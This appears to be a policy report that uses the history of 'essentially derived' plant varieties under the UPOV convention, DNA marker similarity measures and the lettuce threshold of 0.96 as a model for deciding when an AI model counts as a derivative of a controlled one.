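# Essentially derived plant varieties and genetic similarity thresholds as a model for testing derivative AI models

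## Basic concepts in plant variety rights, DNA comparison and AI model weights

A plant variety right, or plant breeder's right, is intellectual property in a new kind of rose, lettuce, maize or other plant. Since 1991 an international treaty has extended that right to "essentially derived" varieties, which are distinct varieties so closely derived from a protected one that selling them requires its owner's consent. Breeders' associations have tried to measure that closeness by comparing DNA, and courts have had to decide how much weight to give the results. Anyone who wants to restrict the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model faces a similar but much newer problem, because someone with a copy can alter it slightly and present the result as a new model.

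### What a plant variety right covers

In law, a variety is a group of plants, at or below the level of a species, that share a set of inherited characteristics, differ from every other group in at least one of them, and keep them from one generation to the next. To obtain a right, a breeder must show that the variety is new (broadly, not yet on sale except within a short grace period), distinct, uniform and stable. The English High Court's judgment in *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (2026), a dispute over mandarin oranges, summarizes these conditions. A variety is distinct if at least one precisely describable characteristic clearly separates it from every variety already commonly known.

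Examiners check whether a candidate variety differs from known varieties by growing the plants. Yu and Chung (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Plant Variety Protection*. Examiners grow the candidate and the known varieties most like it for two seasons at two sites, and record their shape, colour and other visible traits. They do not judge merit, so a new variety can pass without being better than existing ones.

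The owner of a plant variety right can stop others from producing, selling, importing, exporting or stocking the variety's propagating material (its seeds, cuttings or budwood). In some circumstances the right also covers the harvested crop. It lasts at least 20 years under the 1991 treaty text. It does not cover experiments or private non-commercial growing, and each country may also allow farmers to resow seed saved from their own harvest.

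The case for such a right is that a new variety takes much more time and work to breed than to copy. Breeding typically takes six or seven years and sometimes ten. Yu and Chung give the example of a commercial maize breeder in the United States who starts with 10 to 15 selected parent plants, raises more than 150,000 offspring from them and discards over 99.9%. A competitor needs only some seed, or a branch to graft, to copy the finished variety.

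These rules come from UPOV, the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva whose initials come from its French name. States founded it in 1961 under a convention they revised in 1972, 1978 and 1991. At the end of 2025 it had 80 members covering 99 states, according to UPOV (2026), with 209,840 rights in force and about 33,850 applications during the year. The 1978 text, which has no rule on essentially derived varieties, is still the latest that 17 of those members have joined. UPOV also publishes explanatory notes on the convention. They are not binding, but lawyers on both sides of a dispute tend to cite them.

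### The breeder's exemption and the gap it left

In the mandarin case, Asda, the supermarket chain defending the claim, argued that every new variety derives to some degree from at least one earlier variety. The High Court accepted this as a feature that distinguishes plant rights from other intellectual property. If each owner could forbid breeding from a protected variety, a breeder might need permission from many earlier owners before making a single cross.

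The convention therefore contains a breeder's exemption, which lets anyone use a protected variety to breed other varieties without the owner's consent. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Exceptions to the Breeder's Right* (2009) give the example of a breeder who crosses protected variety A with unprotected variety B to obtain variety C. The breeder needs no permission to make the cross, and needs permission to sell C only if C is an essentially derived variety of A, is not clearly distinguishable from A, or requires repeated use of A to produce, as with hybrid seed that growers must remake from its parents each time.

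The freedom to breed predates the rule on derived varieties, which did not change it. UPOV (2004) issued a short statement to clear up confusion, confirming that breeding from a protected variety needs no authorisation under either the 1978 or the 1991 text. The 1991 text instead changed the position of breeders who want to sell the resulting variety.

Before then, the exemption and the easy distinctness test together left a gap in protection, which Asda's lawyers illustrated with a hypothetical apple. A breeder runs a long and expensive programme and produces an unusually crisp and juicy apple, whose trees sell at a premium. A second breeder then uses modern molecular techniques to introduce a small mutation that puts a tiny spot at the base of each leaf. The resulting variety is distinct because of the spot, uniform and stable because every tree shows it in every generation, and new because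 nobody has sold the variety before. The second breeder therefore gets a separate right and can sell trees bearing the same crisp, juicy apple in direct competition with the first breeder.

This is an advocate's hypothetical and an easy one, because buyers don't choose apple trees by the base of their leaves. If the second breeder had changed how sweet the fruit was or how long it kept, it would be much less obvious who deserved the sales. But the example shows why the drafters of the 1991 text wanted a category between a copy and an independent variety. A breeder may create an essentially derived variety without permission, but needs consent to market it.

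To apply such a rule, someone has to show, using both records and genetic evidence, that the spotted apple came almost entirely from the crisp one.

### Genotype, phenotype and the ways of making a variety

A plant's genotype is its complete genetic make-up. Its phenotype is what an observer can see or measure, such as height, colour, taste and the number of seeds in a fruit. The two apples above have almost identical genotypes, and their phenotypes differ in one trivial respect. Genotype and phenotype match only loosely, partly because surroundings also affect phenotype. A Nadorcott mandarin tree, the subject of the English case, bears seedless fruit under a net and seedy fruit if bees bring it pollen from a compatible variety, with no change in its genes. A small genetic change can also have a large visible effect, or none.

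Breeders have several ways of getting from one variety to the next, and these leave very different amounts of the starting genome in place.

Crossing means fertilising one plant with pollen from another. Pollen and ovules form after a random reshuffling of genetic material, and each carries half the normal number of chromosomes. Each offspring therefore gets about half its genome from each parent, in its own combination. For the same reason, even a plant that fertilises itself produces seedlings that differ from it. Growers who want exact copies of a fruit tree or a rose avoid seed and graft a piece of the plant onto another root.

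Backcrossing means crossing the offspring with one of its parents again, and usually repeating this several times. A breeder who has a fine variety that lacks, say, resistance to a disease can cross it with a resistant plant, pick out the resistant offspring, and return each generation to the fine variety. Each return halves what remains, on average, of the other plant's contribution. After the first cross the fine variety accounts for 50% of the genome. After *n* backcrosses its expected share is

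1 − (1/2)^(*n*+1)

which gives 75% after one, 87.5% after two and 99.2% after six. Yu and Chung likewise put the figure at more than 99% by the sixth backcross. These are averages, and individual plants scatter around them. A breeder who uses DNA tests to choose the plants that have kept most of the fine variety can get there in fewer rounds.

A mutation is a change in a plant's DNA. It can arise by accident, as when one branch of a rose bush flowers in a new colour, or a breeder can induce it with radiation or chemicals. The mutant has a single parent and shares that parent's genome apart from the changes. Genome editing, a newer technique, lets a breeder choose the change, which may be only a few letters of DNA.

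An ordinary cross between two different varieties produces offspring with about half their genome from each parent, while six backcrosses, a mutation or an edit leaves nearly all of one parent's genome in place. Laboratories can detect a difference that large, which made DNA similarity look like a promising test of derivation. Intermediate cases are harder to classify. Plants from one backcross and from two differ by an average of 12.5 percentage points in the share of their genome that comes from the repeatedly used parent, and no biological boundary separates them.

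### What DNA markers record

A plant's genome can contain billions of chemical letters, written A, C, G and T. For most of the period in which breeders argued over thresholds, reading the whole genome of every variety was impractical, so they sampled it with DNA markers. A DNA marker is a position or fragment of DNA that differs between plants and that a laboratory can score. *A Brief Review of Molecular Techniques to Assess Plant Diversity* (Arif, Bakir and colleagues, 2010) explains the three types that matter most here.

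AFLP stands for amplified fragment length polymorphism. The laboratory cuts the whole genome with enzymes, copies a selection of the fragments many times and sorts the copies by length, so that each length appears as a band. Each plant's record is a row of ones and zeros showing which bands are present and which are absent. One reaction yields 40 to 50 fragments, according to the review *Simple Sequence Repeat Polymorphisms (SSRPs) for Evaluation of Molecular Diversity*. The laboratory needs no prior knowledge of the plant's DNA sequence, but the fragments are anonymous, and a band does not normally show whether the plant has one copy of the fragment or two.

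Simple sequence repeat (SSR) markers, also called microsatellites, are places in the genome where a motif of one to six DNA letters repeats many times, as in CACACA. The number of repeats varies considerably between plants. The test measures the length of the repeated stretch at a known place and detects both of the plant's copies when they differ. Developing the test for a new species can be slow and costly.

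A single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a position in the DNA where some plants have one letter and others have another. A SNP test records which letter or letters a plant carries there. A single SNP provides little information because there are usually only two possible letters, but machines can read large numbers of SNPs cheaply.

These differences affect any score based on the markers. An inbred plant carries the same version of each marker on both copies of its chromosomes. Two unrelated inbred plants will therefore match by chance half the time at a SNP with two equally common letters, and one time in ten at an SSR with ten equally common lengths. Real frequencies are uneven, so these figures are idealised, but they show why a match rate of 60% would be unremarkable on the SNPs and striking on the SSRs.

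### Jaccard similarity, and how the choice of markers moves it

For bands that are either present or absent, the measure that recurs in this history is Jaccard similarity: the markers two plants share, divided by all the markers found in at least one of them. Let *a* be the number of bands that both plants have, *b* the number that only the first has and *c* the number that only the second has. Then

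Jaccard similarity = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The score ranges from 0, for plants with no bands in common, to 1, for plants with identical bands. Suppose, for example, that two plants share 200 bands, five more appear only in the first, and three appear only in the second. Their score is 200 / 208, or 0.962.

The formula leaves out bands that neither plant has, though there is some disagreement about whether it should. *A Review of Methods for Cluster Analysis of Marker Data* (1997), a UPOV working paper by German experts, gives an example with three plants and four band positions. Plant *x* has the last two bands, *z* has the last three and *y* has all four. By Jaccard similarity, *z* is closer to *y* (0.75) than to *x* (0.67). The simple matching coefficient, which counts a shared absence as an agreement, gives both pairs 0.75. The paper's reason for leaving out shared absences is that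 a missing band is noticed only if some other plant in the study has it. Counting them would therefore make a pair's score depend on which other plants were studied. A plant can also lose a fragment in several ways, so a shared absence is weak evidence of common descent.

There is also a case for the simple matching coefficient, which counts shared absences. Reif, Melchinger and Frisch (2005), in *Genetical and Mathematical Properties of Similarity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, compared ten measures and concluded that the right choice depends on the markers, the plants and the purpose. For detecting essentially derived varieties, they wanted a measure that changes linearly with the degree of shared ancestry. Rogers' distance, which is based on differences in gene frequencies, does so for inbred lines. When each band position behaves as a single gene with two versions, Rogers' distance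 equals one minus the simple matching coefficient.

A third measure, the Dice coefficient, gives double weight to shared bands: 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*). It always ranks pairs of plants in the same order as Jaccard similarity. Either score can be converted into the other, since Dice equals 2*J* / (1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard score. A pair that scores 0.80 by Jaccard scores 0.89 by Dice. Converting either score to simple matching requires a count of the bands absent from both plants.

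The choice of markers changes the similarity score even when the formula stays the same. Suppose two plants share 40 bands and differ in 10, all at positions that vary within the species. Their Jaccard similarity is 40 / 50, or 0.80. If we also include 60 bands that every plant of the species carries, they all count as shared and the score rises to 100 / 110, or 0.91, even though they don't help determine whether one plant came from the other. The table shows the same calculation for a more distant pair.

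| Illustration (invented numbers) | Shared bands | Unshared bands | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, variable bands only | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Close pair, with 60 universal bands added | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Distant pair, variable bands only | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Distant pair, with 60 universal bands added | 70 | 40 | 0.64 |

The plants are the same in each case, but a rule that treated any similarity above 0.85 as suspect would flag the close pair only on the second set of markers. The distant pair's similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.64, so the two plants would look related to anyone who did not know about the universal bands. A threshold therefore has a fixed meaning only when the markers and the formula are specified.

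Two plants can show bands of the same length that come from different stretches of DNA. According to *Homoplasy corrected estimation of genetic similarity from AFLP bands*, the Dice coefficient therefore overestimates the true share of common fragments. These similarity scores are estimates, and their error depends partly on how many bands the laboratory has scored.

### Model weights and the question for AI

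The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and the accompanying software can run and change the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents, which changes its weights, often only slightly. Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The new model may differ in size and design and need not contain any of the old one's weights. In this report, a derivative model is any model made from another by these methods, by a longer period of further training, or by pruning, which removes weights that contribute little.

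A law or agreement that forbids anyone to transfer or use a model's weights without permission is easy to evade if it covers only that exact set of numbers. Changing one weight in its last decimal place produces a file that fails an identity check but behaves the same in practice. This is the same problem as in the leaf spot example, and the change takes almost no effort. Whoever drafts the control therefore has to extend it to modified models and decide how far. If it covered every model with some connection to the original, it could include one trained on a few thousand of the original's answers among billions of other examples. It could also discourage the kind of building on earlier work that the breeder's exemption is meant to protect.

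A numeric cutoff is an obvious way to decide whether one AI model is a derivative of another. An inspector would measure the similarity between the two models' weights, and above a certain value the law would treat the later model as a derivative of the earlier one, or at least require its developer to show that it is not. Plant breeders had much the same idea in the 1990s, with DNA in place of weights, and have since seen it applied, disputed in court and sometimes passed over. What does their experience imply for using such a cutoff when the earlier model's weights are controlled?

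## A treaty definition without a number (1991)

Delegates adopted the rule on essentially derived varieties, Article 14(5), at a diplomatic conference that UPOV held in Geneva from 4 to 19 March 1991. The conference minutes appear in UPOV's *Records of the Diplomatic Conference for the Revision of the International Convention* (1992). The rule contains no percentage, no limit on the number of differences and no method for measuring either.

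One reason for the rule was that it was easy to obtain a separate right for a trivially different plant. Joël Guiard, a French delegate in 1991 who later chaired UPOV's technical committee, recalled another in UPOV's *Seminar on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2013). In the 1980s genetic engineers had learned to add a single gene to an existing variety. If they patented the gene, the original breeder could not sell the modified plant without their permission. They needed no permission from the breeder, although they had used the entire variety.

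Before the conference, governments and breeders had considered three remedies. The owner of the initial variety might get a veto over sales, a right to fair payment only, or a veto that would be reduced to a right to payment if the new variety was a substantial improvement. The conference chose the veto, with no exception for improvements. Guiard recalled that the preparatory meetings had not discussed the definition in depth, even though the veto now depended on it.

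### The three conditions

A variety is essentially derived from an initial variety only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is predominantly derived from the initial variety, or from another variety that is itself predominantly derived from it, "while retaining the expression of the essential characteristics" that result from the initial variety's genotype.
2. It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
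3. It conforms to the initial variety in the expression of those essential characteristics, except for differences that "result from the act of derivation".

The first condition concerns a variety's history as well as its traits. Guiard explained that it applies only if the other breeder used the initial variety. A variety bred from different plants falls outside the rule, however similar it is. Similarity in DNA or appearance can therefore only be evidence of derivation.

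The treaty does not define "essential characteristics", a term that appears nowhere else in it. Essential characteristics are the heritable traits that give a variety its main features, performance or value, and they need not be the traits examiners use to test distinctness. Asda's lawyers told the High Court, for example, that petal colour is likely to be essential to an ornamental rose but not to a carrot, and sweetness to a plum but not to a holly.

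The second condition is the ordinary distinctness test, which a difference as small as a spot on a leaf can satisfy. It separates derived varieties from copies, which the owner controls under a different clause of the same article.

For the third condition, the treaty gives examples of acts of derivation: selecting a natural or induced mutant, a somaclonal variant (a plant that changed while growing in tissue culture), or an unusual individual from plants of the initial variety; backcrossing; and genetic engineering. These methods "may" produce an essentially derived variety, but they do not always do so, and other methods can too.

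### Chains of descent

The owner of an initial variety has rights over varieties derived from it only "where the protected variety is not itself an essentially derived variety". UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023) illustrate this with a chain. One breeder creates variety A, a second derives B from A, a third derives C from B, and others continue as far as Z. If A is protected and each later variety meets the three conditions, anyone who sells B, C or Z needs the consent of A's owner. The owner of B has no such right over C, even if B is also protected.

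Guiard said the purpose was to avoid a cascade of dependency. Without this limit, the seller of Z might need consent from the owners of all 25 earlier varieties. If B's owner accuses a breeder of derivation, the breeder can also use the limit as a defence by showing that B is itself essentially derived from an older variety.

B's owner does not gain rights over C after A's protection expires, either. The president of the conference confirmed that B would still be an essentially derived variety then, in reply to a question from the delegate of ASSINSEL, an international association of plant breeders.

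Because the comparison is always with A, small steps can add up. Suppose that each variety keeps 98% of its predecessor's genome and that no later change restores what an earlier one removed. The tenth variety after A then keeps 0.98^10, or about 82%, of A's genome. Each variety is close to its predecessor, but the treaty does not specify whether a variety that keeps 82% of A's genome is still predominantly derived from A.

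A variety can have only one initial variety. UPOV infers this in its notes from the word "predominantly", since a variety cannot get most of its genome from each of two sources. An ordinary cross that gets about half its genome from each parent therefore has no initial variety, so neither parent's owner can claim it under this rule.

### Retaining and conforming

The first and third conditions are hard to reconcile. Suppose a breeder irradiates a protected red rose whose petal colour is an essential characteristic, and obtains a white mutant. On an ordinary reading of the first condition, the mutant has not retained an essential characteristic, so it is not essentially derived. Under the third condition, the white petals don't count against the mutant because the act of derivation produced them, and the mutant otherwise conforms to the red rose.

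In the mandarin case, each side argued that the other's reading made part of the definition redundant. Nador Cott Protection, which was suing Asda, argued that the third condition would add nothing if a derived variety had to keep every essential characteristic. Asda replied that the act of derivation usually accounts for all the genetic differences between two such varieties. If a court disregarded all those differences, every predominantly derived variety would be essentially derived, and the mention of essential characteristics would be unnecessary.

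Asda proposed reconciling the conditions by distinguishing adding a characteristic from changing one. Under this distinction, a rose that keeps its red petals and gains a new trait can be essentially derived, but one whose petals turn white cannot. The High Court reached much the same reading in 2026, which gives both conditions a role but depends on telling an addition from a change. Resistance to mildew might look like an addition, but a lawyer could call it a change in how the rose responds to mildew, which affects what growers spend on spraying.

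Guiard explained the overlap differently. The first condition mainly concerns a variety's origin and the third its resemblance to the initial variety, and plants with different genetic backgrounds can look alike. That is a good reason to have two conditions, but it doesn't explain why the first also requires a variety to retain its essential characteristics. CIOPORA, an association of breeders of ornamental and fruit varieties, considered the two provisions inconsistent, and in 2013 UPOV still listed the relationship between them as unresolved.

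### What the delegates changed

The problem was less serious in the draft that the delegates received. Its first condition required predominant derivation, "particularly through methods which have the effect of conserving the essential characteristics", and then listed the methods. In the draft, "conserving" described the effect of certain methods, but in the adopted version "retaining" is a requirement that the new variety itself must meet.

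The minutes of the main debate show no decision to make the definition stricter. The United States proposed wording that linked predominant derivation more clearly to the conservation of essential characteristics and moved the examples of methods after it. Its delegate said this was not meant to change the substance, and the conference referred the proposal to the drafting committee. Bart Kiewiet, who spoke for the Netherlands in 1991 and later headed the EU's plant variety office, said in 2002 that the final wording came from a "not entirely successful attempt to simplify" the draft. Asda argued that the draft had already required conservation. The draft's word "particularly" weakens that argument, because it makes the conserving methods look like leading examples rather than a strict requirement. But the United Kingdom copied the adopted wording into its statute, and the High Court had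 to apply that wording.

Japan wanted to delete the list of methods, fearing that readers would assume every variety made by one of these methods was essentially derived. The proposal lost by nine votes to eight, with three abstentions. The final text nevertheless moved the list into a separate paragraph, introduced by "for example".

Germany came closest to proposing a numerical limit. Under its definition, a derived variety would be a direct descendant that kept the initial variety's characteristics "subject to a very small number of modifications". Japan supported the definition, but the French delegate worried that "direct" might exclude a variety bred through an intermediate one. The British delegate, Mr Ardley, objected that the number of modifications did not reflect their relative importance, since even a few could have a large effect on the variety. (The High Court's account of the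 debate mistakenly links his reply to a Japanese proposal.) The conference rejected the German definition by 14 votes to four, with two abstentions.

The British objection is strong. A leaf spot that no buyer notices and a petal colour that might create a new market would each count as one changed trait. Any cutoff that counted changes to an AI model's weights without considering their effects would have the same problem.

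Poland suggested requiring a derived variety to share "the majority of the essential characteristics". The Dutch delegate replied that a majority starts at 51% and that this was not nearly enough. No other delegation seconded the proposal, and nobody suggested a higher figure.

The delegates also removed a genetic test. In the draft, the third condition required the derived variety to conform to the initial variety's genotype. Japan's delegate, Mr Hayakawa, said that similarity between genotypes was very difficult to check and proposed comparing the characteristics that the genotype produces. The conference agreed by consensus. Guiard later confirmed that the main reason was the lack of a clear method for assessing genomic conformity. Better laboratory methods could weaken this practical objection. The delegates did not decide that genetic similarity was irrelevant, and it could still serve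 as evidence of predominant derivation under the first condition.

### The guidelines that UPOV postponed

Several delegations doubted that anyone could apply the definition consistently. Australia's delegate called it legally imprecise and technically flawed, and predicted litigation. Japan therefore proposed a resolution asking UPOV to begin work on standard guidelines immediately after the conference. UPOV's Secretary-General, Arpad Bogsch, understood the guidelines to be nonbinding typical examples.

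The French delegate asked whom the guidelines would address, since UPOV normally advised governments but breeders would enforce this right. The British delegate and ASSINSEL also thought that authorities should not decide which varieties were essentially derived. No delegation opposed the resolution, although Denmark, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom said they would abstain.

UPOV's office soon produced a draft, and Raimundo Lavignolle, the head of Argentina's plant variety register, recounted its history at the 2013 seminar. The draft required a derived variety to retain "virtually the whole genotype" of the initial one and said that the differences resulting from derivation should be "one or very few". This was close to the limit that the conference had just rejected, and UPOV's 2023 notes set no upper limit on the number of differences. During the discussions, someone proposed that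 national laws could modify the burden of proof. UPOV left that to its members, and Israel later put such a rule in its statute.

In April 1993 two UPOV committees decided it was too early to give examples and postponed the guidelines indefinitely. They expected a working group on DNA profiling to help define essentially derived varieties. UPOV adopted its first explanatory notes on these varieties in October 2009, so for 16 years after the postponement breeders had no official guidance on how to apply the treaty definition.

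### Different definitions in national and EU law

Legislators had to put the rule into law in the meantime, and not all of them copied the treaty's wording. The EU's 1994 regulation on plant variety rights leaves out the "while retaining" clause. It requires predominant derivation, distinctness, and that the new variety conform "essentially" to the initial one in its characteristics, again setting aside differences that result from the act of derivation. Kiewiet defended this as faithful to the conference's intent. The United Kingdom, although an EU member at the time, followed the treaty's wording closely in its Plant Varieties Act 1997.

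Australia's Plant Breeder's Rights Act 1994 takes a narrower approach. A derived variety must retain the initial variety's essential characteristics and must not have "any important (as distinct from cosmetic) features" that distinguish it. A breeder who adds an important feature therefore escapes the rule, even if the new variety keeps every original characteristic. This is close to an idea the conference had not adopted, that substantial improvements should be treated more leniently, except that the original owner receives nothing.

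Japan's Plant Variety Protection and Seed Act of 1998 ties the definition to breeding methods, including mutant selection, backcrossing and genetic engineering, and allows a ministerial ordinance to specify others. The new variety must also keep the main characteristics of the initial one. Japan gave methods a larger role in its own law than its delegates had wanted in the treaty.

The red rose example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the irradiated mutant is distinct and its breeder is certain of its parentage. In one version its petals turn white, and in the other they stay red but the plant becomes resistant to mildew, a trait growers value highly.

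| Law | Red petals turn white | Petals stay red, mildew resistance added |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, following the treaty | Not essentially derived, because it has not retained petal colour | Essentially derived, if resistance counts as an addition |
| European Union | Probably essentially derived, because the mutation caused the difference | Probably essentially derived |
| Australia | Not essentially derived | Not essentially derived, because resistance is an important difference |
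| Japan | Depends on whether petal colour is a main characteristic | Probably essentially derived, because mutant selection is a listed method |

These answers come from reading the statutes, not from decided cases, though the High Court acknowledged that the EU text might lead to a different result from the British one. Each mutant's DNA similarity to the red rose is the same in every jurisdiction, so no single threshold could reproduce all of these answers.

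## Thresholds set from varieties already on the market: lettuce and roses (1994 to 2004)

With UPOV's guidelines postponed, breeders began to look for a similarity threshold themselves. In 1994 ASSINSEL, the association that had taken part in the 1991 conference and later became the International Seed Federation (ISF), studied essential derivation in tomatoes, but nothing came of it. *Essential Derivation in Lettuce* (Le Buanec, Bruins and colleagues, 2003) calls the results "not very relevant" because most tomato varieties on sale are hybrids. A hybrid is the first generation of a cross between two inbred lines. If a competitor copies one of those lines and crosses it with a different line, the resulting tomato gets only half its genome from the copy. Comparing tomatoes on sale is therefore a poor way to find copied lines.

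The association got further with perennial ryegrass, a pasture plant. After a study in 1997 and 1998, its forage section proposed a provisional limit on genetic distance, and ISF adopted a code of conduct based on it in 2002. The breeders were cautious in this code, which UPOV's *Article 14(5) of the 1991 Act* (2007) reprints. Companies that signed it promised to claim nothing for derived varieties that came out in the first two years. For the next three years they would license such varieties at half the normal royalty. ISF hoped these terms would persuade companies to join, so that it could refine the limit with new data.

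Under ISF's 2003 position paper, the owner of the initial variety would ordinarily have to prove that the new variety was essentially derived from it. A similarity score above the threshold would not settle the question, but it would shift the burden of proof, so the other breeder would have to show that the new variety was not predominantly derived. Strong visible similarity could also shift the burden, without any DNA test.

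In 2000 the federation set up a working group on lettuce. Lettuce fertilises itself, so a variety is close to a single inbred line, and its DNA can be compared directly with another variety's.

### Three ways to choose a number

The group considered three principles for setting the threshold, which it called upper tail, outlier and pedigree.

Under the upper-tail principle, the laboratory measures the similarity of every pair of varieties in a reference set and ranks the pairs. It then sets the threshold near the top, typically within the highest 5% of scores. Any pair that scores above the threshold is suspect.

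Under the pedigree principle, breeders first agree which breeding methods produce a derived variety and then set the similarity threshold to match (Noli, Teriaca and colleagues, 2013, *Criteria for the definition of similarity thresholds for identifying essentially derived varieties*). For example, if they agreed that two backcrosses were enough to produce a derived variety, they would measure how similar twice-backcrossed plants are to the variety they came from.

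Le Buanec and colleagues name the outlier principle without defining it. In statistics, an outlier is a value that lies far from the rest, so the principle would presumably flag pairs separated from all the others by a visible gap, and it would work only where such a gap exists.

The group chose the upper tail. It gave no reason in its report, but UPOV's *Determining a Threshold for Genetic Conformity in Potato Seedlings* (2014), by the Scottish researcher Alex Reid, gives the usual one, which is that the method requires no knowledge of a variety's parents. This is an advantage when competitors keep their breeding records secret. The pedigree principle would also have required breeders to agree on which methods count as derivation.

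The drawback is that every set of varieties has a top 5%, whether it contains no derived varieties or dozens. Noli and colleagues describe the reference population as made up of independent varieties. In such a population, the share of pairs above the threshold estimates how often the test will raise a false alarm. The lettuce group used varieties already on the market, without knowing how many were independent.

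### What the lettuce scores looked like

The study covered 35 Greenhouse varieties (butterhead lettuces for heated glasshouses), 21 Field Summer varieties (butterheads for outdoor growing) and 27 Salinas-type Iceberg varieties. The laboratory compared the varieties using AFLP markers and Jaccard similarity. It counted every band, including those that all the lettuces shared, which raises the scores. The markers clearly separated the three types, so the group ranked the pairs within each type.

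In 2003 the group proposed a threshold of 0.96 for butterhead lettuce. For Iceberg, the upper-tail principle gave 0.986, but the group proposed no threshold because the varieties differed too little from one another.

| | Greenhouse | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Varieties | 35 | 27 |
| Possible pairs | 595 | 351 |
| Score that 5% of pairs exceed | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Pairs above 0.96 | 20 (3.4%) | At least 39 (11%) |
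| Pairs above 0.96 from different companies | 2 | At least 31 |

Among the Greenhouse lettuces, the 95th percentile of similarity between pairs is 0.954, just below the proposed threshold of 0.96. A threshold of 0.954 would put one in 20 existing pairs under suspicion, and the rounded figure of 0.96 put about one in 30 under suspicion.

The 20 pairs above 0.96 are a small share of the total, but because each variety belongs to 34 pairs, they involve 19 of the 35 varieties. More than half the Greenhouse lettuces in the study therefore had at least one suspiciously close relative. Few of these pairs would have led to a dispute, because in 18 of them both varieties appear to belong to the same company, judging by the codes in the rankings. Among the Iceberg varieties, however, most of the close pairs were between varieties from different companies, and three varieties from three companies had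 identical profiles.

The measurements were also too coarse to separate pairs near the threshold reliably. ISF later estimated the margin of error for high scores at about 0.014 either way. At least 31 Greenhouse pairs lie within that distance of the 0.96 threshold, some above it and some below, so a second laboratory run could have moved many of them across it.

The group also compared the butterheads on the visible traits that examiners use to test distinctness. The correlation between DNA similarity and visible similarity was 0.20. This was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it means that one measure accounted for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in the other. Two lettuces could be very similar on one measure and quite different on the other. The treaty's third condition concerns the expression of essential characteristics, which the study did not test directly. But a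 DNA score that predicts visible traits in general so poorly is weak evidence that two varieties share the essential ones.

### The sister-line problem

Some members of the group voluntarily disclosed the pedigrees of their closest pairs. According to Le Buanec and colleagues, none of these varieties was essentially derived. They were sister lines, which a breeder had taken from the same cross and selected separately a few generations later. Three such pairs are in the Greenhouse ranking, with scores of 0.999, 0.985 and 0.974. A fourth pair, at 0.970, is a variety and one of its parents.

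Sister lines fall outside the treaty's definition of an essentially derived variety because neither is derived from the other. But a simple calculation shows that a similarity score cannot distinguish them from varieties made by repeated backcrossing.

Suppose a breeder crosses two inbred lettuces and lets every later generation fertilise itself. Breeders call the hybrid F1, its offspring F2, and so on. At the positions where the parents differ, the F1 plant carries both versions everywhere. Each round of self-fertilisation halves the share of these positions that remain mixed, to a half in F2, a quarter in F3 and an eighth in F4. If the breeder now raises two lines from a single F3 plant until both are uniform, they can differ only in the quarter that was still mixed, and there they will settle on the same version half the time. On average they therefore differ at one-eighth of the positions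 where the original parents differed. If *s* is the share of positions at which those parents match, then

similarity of the two sister lines = 1 − (1 − *s*)/8

A variety produced by two backcrosses keeps, on average, one-eighth of the other parent's genome. It therefore differs from the repeatedly used parent at one-eighth of the positions where the two parents differed. Two sister lines from one F3 plant differ from each other by the same amount. If the parents match at 80% of positions, both pairs score 0.975. Sister lines from one F4 plant likewise score the same as a variety produced by three backcrosses and its repeatedly used parent. These averages ignore the breeder's selection, but testing more markers would not separate the scores, because the two breeding histories produce the same amount of difference.

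Barley breeders met the same problem. *Statistical Aspects of Essential Derivation* (Law and van Eeuwijk, 2003) describes an EU-funded comparison of 46 barley varieties. About 5% of the pairs were more than 95% similar, and most of these were sister lines or varieties from the same breeder.

The lettuce pedigrees do not show how often a high score is a false alarm, because members chose which ones to disclose and a company that had copied a rival's lettuce was unlikely to reveal it. Notes beside the Iceberg ranking suggest that some high scores were not false alarms. They describe one pair with identical profiles as "possible copies", and another as the products of five and six backcrosses in the same cross. Each variety in the second pair would be expected to have more than 98% of its genome from the repeatedly used parent, so it is a strong candidate for having been derived from that parent.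 The top of the ranking thus included both false alarms and likely derivations, and telling them apart required breeding records.

The harm this does depends on what happens above the threshold. If a high score only means that a breeder must produce records, the owner of a sister line can answer the accusation, but has to disclose confidential files to do so. If the score alone decides the case, that breeder loses regardless of what the records show.

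### The number breeders adopted in 2004

In May 2004 ISF's vegetable and ornamental section adopted a threshold of 0.96 for all three types of lettuce, including Iceberg, for which the working group had proposed no number a year earlier. It reasoned that the genetic variation in the butterhead groups should be "a standard to be complied with". It added that many of the Iceberg pairs above 0.96 might be cases of derivation, judging by how breeders had produced the varieties.

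The 0.96 threshold described how similar butterheads on the market already were, but for Iceberg it prescribed how far apart varieties ought to be, and at least one existing pair in nine failed. There is a good argument for prescribing a distance, because a percentile rises as a market becomes more uniform. If companies had been copying one another's Iceberg lettuces for years, a threshold set strictly from the upper tail of existing similarities would give them a more lenient test.

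But a small gene pool also produces close varieties without any copying. If two companies independently cross the same two popular lettuces and each breeds a uniform line from the cross, the two lines differ, on average, at half of the positions where the parents differ. When the parents match at 80% of positions, the lines have a similarity score of 0.90, which is too low to raise suspicion. When the parents match at 94%, which is not unusual for Iceberg, the score is 0.97, which is high enough to put both companies under suspicion even though they only did ordinary breeding.

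Under ISF's guidelines, a score above 0.96 only starts a discussion between the two breeders. If they cannot settle, the owner of the initial variety may ask for arbitration. The arbitrators may then shift the burden of proof and ask the other breeder to open the breeding records to a neutral expert. Arbitration applies only to parties who have agreed to it. ISF's general arbitration rules require the burden to shift once the tribunal is convinced that a score exceeds the threshold, and the accused breeder must then prove that the variety was not predominantly derived.

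The guidelines came with a technical protocol that breeders had to follow exactly. It specified leaf samples from ten plants of each variety, ten named AFLP reactions and the Jaccard formula. Anyone who wanted to replace the markers had to show that the new ones ranked pairs of varieties in much the same order and with similar precision. This is a sensible test of the markers, but passing it does not show that the same threshold still applies, because two sets of markers can rank all pairs in the same order and still give the same pair different similarity scores.

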